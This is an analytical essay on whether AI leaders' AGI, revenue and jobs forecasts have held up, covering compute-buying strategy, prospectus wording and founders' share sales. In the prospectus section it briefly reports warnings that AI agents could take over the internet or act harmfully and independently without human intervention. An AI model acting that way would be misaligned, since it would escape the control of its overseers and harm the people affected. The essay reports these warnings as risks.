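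The complaint about tests has held up better. Most benchmarks contain only tasks that software can mark automatically, but much real work can't be marked that way. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* found in 2026 that AI could often complete enormous software engineering tasks when the results were easy to check. Mathematical proofs are also easy to check, but a legal strategy or a hiring decision may take years to prove right or wrong. The low scores on freelance projects suggest that AI is much weaker when its work can't be checked automatically.

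The sceptic may still be right about AGI by 2032, but a probability below 0.1% was overconfident. If the past year's results were 20 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2032 as if it isn't, someone who began at 0.1% would still put the probability at only about 2%, even though two of the main reasons for doubt had failed within a year.

Other sceptics have done better on narrower questions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would manage more than four of the tasks he and the researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this correct. But Marcus also dismissed Schmidt's forecast about mathematics as "pure fantasy".

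The leaders, except for Musk, have therefore forecast capabilities better than the sceptics and most of the experts. When they were wrong, it was usually because an advance they predicted came later than they expected.

### Economic effects have been slower

The leaders' forecasts about work are less impressive. Altman predicted that AI agents would "join the workforce" in 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as missed. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, said in 2025 that AI would probably do any job done on a screen "better, faster, and cheaper by next year". Less than a month before that deadline, AI still can't do this.

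Geoffrey Hinton made the best-known error of this kind in 2016, when he said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, so software that did it well would not necessarily replace anyone.

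Most companies have yet to see much financial benefit from AI. In McKinsey's August 2026 report *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before. Todd finds no large effect on national output or total employment so far, as he and most other forecasters had expected. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a report that Meta abandoned a plan to cut some teams by 60% and rely on AI agents. It also lists a Stanford study that found a 19% fall in entry-level employment in fields affected by AI, so the effects may be larger for young workers than the national totals suggest.

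Even a capable technology can be slow to affect the economy, because when a better model comes out, firms still have to reorganise their work, check what AI produces and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Leaders who spend their days with the newest models may underestimate these delays. On jobs and economic growth, sceptics and cautious forecasters have so far been better calibrated than the leaders who predicted rapid change.

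AI companies' own revenue is an important exception, because forecasts of it have been too low. Epoch AI reports that the 421 people in its survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual rate of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Superforecasters expected $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* projected only $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

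Enthusiasts have also overestimated revenue. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which now looks too high. In May 2026 a sceptic in another online debate offered to bet that Anthropic's annual revenue rate would not reach $125 billion by the end of the year. The rate was $68 billion in the third quarter, so the sceptic would lose only if it nearly doubled in three months.

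Investors care more about revenue than about theorems or national output, and most forecasters have underestimated it. But if Amodei's January 2026 forecast of one to two years slips as much as the shorter forecasts Todd examined, powerful AI could arrive as late as January 2032. If revenue stalled in the meantime, Anthropic would struggle to pay for the computing power it has already ordered, so even an honest error of a few years could be very costly for its shareholders.

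## Are they hedging against being wrong?

A leader who thinks AGI will probably arrive within three years, but knows it could take longer, has good reason to prepare for both outcomes. The leaders of AI companies may be hedging in this way, expecting AGI soon but running their companies to survive if it comes late. Critics conclude from the same preparations that the leaders don't expect AGI soon.

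### Advertising, video and consulting

Critics ask why a company about to build something worth trillions of dollars would bother with advertising, a video app or consulting. Altman once called advertising a "last resort" for ChatGPT, but OpenAI began testing it on free users in early 2026, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI's $122B Round and Altman's New Deal for AI*. OpenAI had already released Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI videos. In May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced nearly identical consulting ventures within hours of each other, both backed by private equity firms.

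AI companies may be selling products to pay bills that fall due before AGI arrives. Even a company certain of AGI in 2029 would have to pay its suppliers in 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* gives unverified projections that OpenAI will spend $85 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026 and 2027. When people mocked Sora in October 2025, Altman replied on X that almost all of OpenAI's research effort went into AGI, and that he hoped products like Sora would help pay for its computing.

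Altman has also given a non-financial reason for releasing products. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman doesn't care how much AGI will cost*, reports that Altman told Stanford students it was better to ship imperfect products early because society needed time to adapt. He said that building AGI "in a basement" while the world carried on unaware would not make OpenAI a good neighbour.

Advertising would be evidence that OpenAI doesn't believe AGI is imminent if it took enough staff and computing power away from research to delay AGI, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it takes. Advertising may also be a weak hedge. TechSpot's *OpenAI's ambitious ad revenue goals look like AI-generated money, analysis says* (2026) reports that the research firm Emarketer seriously doubts OpenAI can meet its advertising targets.

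The consulting ventures are harder to explain, because AI that could do any office job should need little help to start work. In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, Amodei said that even very good AI spreads through the economy at a limited speed. He said a large company that wants Claude for 3,000 programmers needs approval from its lawyers and security staff, and its executives have to explain the cost to managers who know little about AI. Patel called this kind of argument "cope", saying that companies hire people all the time and that an AI could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes.

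Patel's objection is strong when applied to AI that meets Amodei's own definition, which includes being able to work like a remote employee. But the consulting ventures sell today's models, which can't do that. The ventures suggest that the companies think present models need a lot of help, but are little evidence of what the companies expect in 2029.

### Teaching models to use spreadsheets

AI developers pay other companies to build practice environments, where a model learns by trial and error to do things like use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that this is a sign AGI is not close. People don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might ever use, because they can learn on the job. If models will soon do the same, he argues, there is no point in teaching them these skills in advance, and if they won't, AGI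 is not imminent.

Patel considers two replies. One is that developers only need to build an AI researcher, which could then work out how models can learn from experience. He finds this very implausible, and points out that an AI researcher would not need to make consultants' PowerPoint slides. The other is that teaching a common skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every customer teach it. Patel accepts this for browsers, but thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace. He describes a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. A developer could train a model for that task, but not for every small task in every laboratory.

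Amodei told Patel that Anthropic trains its models on many tasks in the hope that they will generalise to others, rather than trying to teach them every skill. He compared this with OpenAI's early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of writing, while GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and began to generalise. He also thought there was a good chance that models would be able to learn on the job within a year or two, though he thought AI might not need that ability to do most of what he expects.

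Teaching a model office skills could make sense even if they did not generalise at all. Suppose training a model to use spreadsheets costs $1 billion and brings in $2 billion a year. A company that knew AGI would make the training worthless in three years would still get $6 billion from it. The training is pointless only if AGI arrives before the training has paid for itself, which takes six months in this example. So Patel's argument works against someone who expects AGI within months, but not someone who expects it in 2029. Patel himself expects it within a decade or two.

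### Revenue forecasts that look too small

In April 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI expected revenue of more than $125 billion in 2029. Battelle (2025), in *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!*, called the forecast "fantasy". OpenAI took in less than $4 billion in 2024, so its revenue would have to double every year for five years.

People who doubted that AGI was near argued instead that if OpenAI expected to own a machine that could do most paid work by 2029, it should have expected far more than $129 billion. Workers worldwide earn about $55 trillion a year, and $129 billion is about 0.2% of that.

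OpenAI's figure may be low because companies usually forecast a typical result, not an average of all possible results. Suppose OpenAI saw a 40% chance that AGI would bring it $2 trillion in 2029, and a 60% chance of $125 billion. The average is $875 billion, but $125 billion is more likely. A company could put $125 billion in its plan and honestly say that AGI by 2029 was a serious possibility, but not that it was nearly certain, unless it also expected most of the money to come later or go to someone else. This is a better explanation than the one some defenders suggested, that OpenAI kept the figure low because investors would not have believed a higher one. That would mean OpenAI gave investors a number it thought was wrong.

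The forecast now looks too low even without AGI. OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to $50 billion in September 2026, and the company expected it to reach $70 billion by the end of the year (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'*). EconoTimes reports a projection of $105 billion for 2027, so OpenAI may reach the old 2029 figure more than a year early. Anthropic also underestimated its revenue. Its most optimistic forecast for 2027, from early 2025, was $34.5 billion, and the company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

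Both companies badly underestimated what they could earn from AI that falls short of AGI, so their old forecasts are weak evidence of what they thought AGI would bring. The forecasts do suggest that the companies gave investors more cautious numbers than their leaders' speeches implied.

### Why Amodei did not buy more computing power

Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was not buying every chip it could get if he expected AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic's spending plans were cautious compared with those of the large cloud companies, which were committing hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

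Amodei was 90% sure that such AI would arrive within ten years. The other 10% covered events like an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories, and some doubt about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars. He called its arrival in one to three years "more like a 50/50 thing". He said he was less certain how quickly revenue would follow. Trillions of dollars might come one year after the technology, or two, or conceivably five.

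A company has to order computing power a year or two before it can use it. Anthropic's annual revenue rate was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. If that continued, the rate would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Amodei said he could order $1 trillion a year of computing power to match, but if revenue came to only $800 billion, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". The company would also go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or if he was right about the technology but expected it a year too soon.

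A simplified example shows why caution can make sense even for someone who thinks high demand is likely. Suppose each dollar spent on computing power earns $1.25 if there is demand for it and nothing if there isn't. Suppose also that there is a 70% chance customers will want $1,000 billion of AI services and a 30% chance they will want only $200 billion. The table shows a company's profit or loss, in billions of dollars, under two plans.

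| Computing power ordered | High demand (70%) | Low demand (30%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 billion | +200 | −600 | −40 |
| $150 billion | +37.5 | +37.5 | +37.5 |

The bold plan would pay off in seven cases out of ten, but it loses money on average. Each extra dollar of computing power, beyond what low demand would fill, earns $1.25 if demand is high and nothing otherwise. The bold plan therefore has the higher expected value only if the chance of high demand is above about 80%, the point at which the expected earnings equal the dollar spent.

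At 90%, the bold plan would gain $120 billion on average, but it would still have a one in ten chance of losing $600 billion. A loss of that size would bankrupt Anthropic, which had less than half that much in cash even after its listing, whereas a company that orders too little can order more the following year.

The threshold depends on how profitable computing power is. In an example Amodei gave Patel, a company spends $100 billion on computing, uses half of it for research and earns $150 billion by serving customers with the other half. Each dollar of computing then earns $1.50, and the threshold falls to about 67%. Amodei put the odds of the technology arriving within three years at about 50%, and revenue might take longer, so his caution fits his stated beliefs. The example slightly understates the value of the bold plan, because a company with too few customers could use the spare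 capacity for research.

Patel objected that a real country of geniuses would not have to wait for customers, because it could start its own companies or do AI research. Amodei replied that the gains from research shrink as spending grows, so $1 trillion a year would not buy much more progress than $300 billion, and a rival who spent $1 trillion might go bankrupt first. He also thought the industry was building on the scale his forecast implied. He estimated that it would add 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and roughly triple that each year, reaching about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, 300 gigawatts would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year.

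Patel concluded that Amodei's plans would also suit someone who thought the world was ten years away from trillions in AI revenue. Amodei said this was not his view and that he found it hard to imagine the industry not reaching trillions before 2030. But Patel is still right about the plans, because in the table $150 billion is the better order whether the chance of high demand is 70% or 10%. Cautious buying therefore doesn't show whether a leader privately believes in AGI.

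Comparing the companies makes their purchases look like an even worse guide to what they believe. Amodei has given earlier and more definite dates than Altman, yet in November 2025 OpenAI's commitments were 70 times its expected annual revenue, while Anthropic's are now about 13 times. The difference may mostly reflect how much risk of ruin each company will accept. Amodei told Patel that some rivals seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet". OpenAI may have become more cautious since November. SmarterX puts OpenAI's planned spending on rented servers at $600 billion or more over five years. That averages at least $120 billion a year, compared with $175 billion in the November plan, though the newer figure may leave out some costs that the older one included.

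Anthropic's results in 2026 support Amodei's account in two ways. Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter. At that rate, it would multiply by about 4.7 in a year, slightly less than the fivefold growth he had said would bankrupt a bold buyer. Anthropic also spent $5.0 billion that quarter on expensive short-term computing contracts, presumably because its caution had led it to order too little in advance.

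Anthropic's long-term orders have since grown to about $900 billion. They average about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030, roughly an eighth of the $1 trillion a year that Amodei warned against. Kahn thinks they could still put heavy pressure on its margins if demand slows. The company has protected itself against growing severalfold a year instead of tenfold, but not against a long period of no growth.

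### Dates without odds

Hedging explains the companies' spending better than it explains their leaders' statements. Someone who thinks a date has a 50% chance of being right can say so, as Amodei did when Patel pressed him. But in March 2025 Anthropic told the US government to expect powerful AI by "late 2026 or early 2027", without giving a probability. Amodei later described nearly the same date to Patel as a hunch that could be off by a year or two.

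He was not entirely consistent within the interview either. He gave about even odds that the technology would arrive in one to three years, and soon afterwards spoke of "very high conviction" that it would arrive within a few years. The two are compatible if "a few" means four or five, but the second remark alone would leave a listener much more confident than the first would.

Amodei is still more open about his odds than most of the others. Altman's remark that the world is "on the eve of the singularity" gives neither a date nor a probability, and Musk expressed little doubt in his claims about robotaxis. A company that is hedging has a commercial reason to leave the odds out, because customers, recruits and investors may respond better to a confident forecast. But then hedging explains only the company's financial accounts, and its public statements need another explanation, such as overconfidence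 or indifference to the truth.

It would be more serious if the leaders privately gave investors lower odds than they gave the public. The best available comparison is between Amodei's public warnings and Anthropic's prospectus. In September, he warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet within six to 12 months. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports this alongside the prospectus's warning that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". The danger is similar, but the prospectus passage has no timeframe.

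Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus, quoted by Nolan, that concern about existential risk exists even "within our organization". That wording is mild, given that the company's chief executive has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible and plays down the danger "quite a lot" in the filing. However, the filing's section on risks of all kinds is more than twice as long as SpaceX's, which Ortutay counted at 38 pages.

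The prospectus and Amodei's essays differ in tone and detail, but their forecasts don't contradict each other. Anyone who bought the shares could also read the essays. Lawyers tend to remove dates and probabilities from a prospectus because a company can be sued over them. Still, a buyer who read only the prospectus would learn that AI might be catastrophic, but not how likely the company's chief executive thinks that is.

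Anthropic had also told investors that it expected to become profitable in 2028. Patel found this odd, since a company that had just built a country of geniuses should want to reinvest everything. Amodei replied that profit in this industry depends mostly on predicting demand. A company makes a profit if it orders too little computing power and has to use most of it for customers, and a loss if it orders too much and has plenty left for research. He called 2028 the company's best guess and said that profit could come as early as 2026. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, then a loss in the third.

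### Refining the goal or protecting the forecast

Leaders can also protect themselves by redefining AGI. If it fails to arrive when they predicted, they can say that the term was never well defined or that they meant something else.

People can have honest reasons to change a definition, such as when models pass a test that turns out to measure less than people had thought. In 2023, Amodei forecast a model that could converse like a well-educated person. Patel later told him that the forecast had come true but that this felt unsatisfying, because Patel had assumed such a model could also do much of the world's office work.

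In his essay, Patel defends changing the definition of AGI. He writes that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of all knowledge work. Since it can't, he concludes that his old definition was too narrow. He expects to revise it again in 2030, when he thinks AI companies will earn hundreds of billions of dollars but still won't have automated all knowledge work.

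A forecaster who can always add another requirement for AGI can never be shown to be wrong, whether they are a sceptic or a promoter. A change to the requirements is more believable if the forecaster makes it before the result is known and the new goal is at least as easy to check as the old one.

Amodei's switch from "AGI" to "powerful AI" does fairly well by this standard. He made it in October 2024, more than a year before the earliest date he gave for its arrival, and listed specific abilities that the AI must have. He has not claimed success early. When Patel raised the idea that AI was already basically AGI, Amodei said he didn't believe it, and that everyone in Washington would know if a country of geniuses existed.

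He was more defensive about his forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code. In the interview he said it had come true "at least at some places", a limit he had not mentioned when he made the forecast. But he also set out harder milestones, which make his future forecasts easier to check. AI would first write all the code, then do 90% of a software engineer's whole job, then do all of the job as it exists today. Finally, demand for software engineers would fall by 90%.

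Altman's changes in wording look more like protection against being wrong. He told CNBC in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term", and he called his own statement that OpenAI had basically built it "spiritual". But he still uses the term. SmarterX quotes a blog post from the spring of 2026 in which he wrote, "Once you see AGI, you can't unsee it", and in June he said he wanted everyone on earth to have a personal AGI. He uses the term to inspire people and backs away from it when someone might hold him to it. Claims about the "singularity", his newer word, are even harder to check.

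### What insiders did with their shares

Anthropic's seven co-founders each sold about $280 million of shares in the listing, or $1.96 billion in total. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, suggests that they "saw the writing on the wall", though he concedes that nobody can know their motives.

The timing does not support him. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), the founders sold to the underwriters at the listing price of $83, which the company had fixed before trading began. The first public trade was at $111.50, and the shares fell to $81.91 over the next few days, so the founders sold before both the rise and the fall. The idea was also months old, since The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* had reported in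 August that Anthropic was planning to let existing shareholders sell.

Amodei sold about 1.4% of his shares and kept about 237 million of them, worth more than $19 billion. A sale that small is consistent with almost any belief about AGI. Someone who was 95% sure that his shares would rise tenfold might still want $280 million in cash, because it would make him rich for life if he was wrong. Someone who expected AGI to make money useless would have a reason to sell and spend now, and someone who thought AGI was a fantasy and the shares were overpriced would also have a reason to sell.

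The shares he kept are not strong evidence of confidence either, because he agreed not to sell them for a time. Founders can sell up to 29% of their holdings about 180 days after the listing. How much they sell then will be more informative, though a desire to diversify would explain a fairly large sale.

Staff had more freedom to sell. Dina (2026), in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*, reports that they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. According to Novaknown, that rule covered up to 315 million shares held by employees, consultants and other insiders, worth about $35 billion at the opening price. Most of them do not have to report their trades, so outsiders don't know how many sold. One director, Chris Liddell, bought about $5 million of shares at the listing price, but a purchase of that size is as weak a signal as the founders' sales.

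The evidence from OpenAI is slightly better. In October 2025 the company let current and former staff sell up to about $10.3 billion of shares to investors, and they sold about $6.6 billion. Many of them evidently preferred to keep shares they could have sold. They may have expected AGI, or just a higher price in the next funding round.

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they keep the pledge, each keeps only 20 cents of every extra dollar that a bold forecast adds to the value of their shares, which weakens the motive to deceive. Some motive remains, since 20% of $19 billion is still nearly $4 billion, and a founder may want money for a cause as badly as for personal use. The pledge also suggests that the founders expect money to matter for years to come. People who thought AGI would soon make money worthless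 would have little reason to pledge it to anyone, unless they planned to give it away very quickly.
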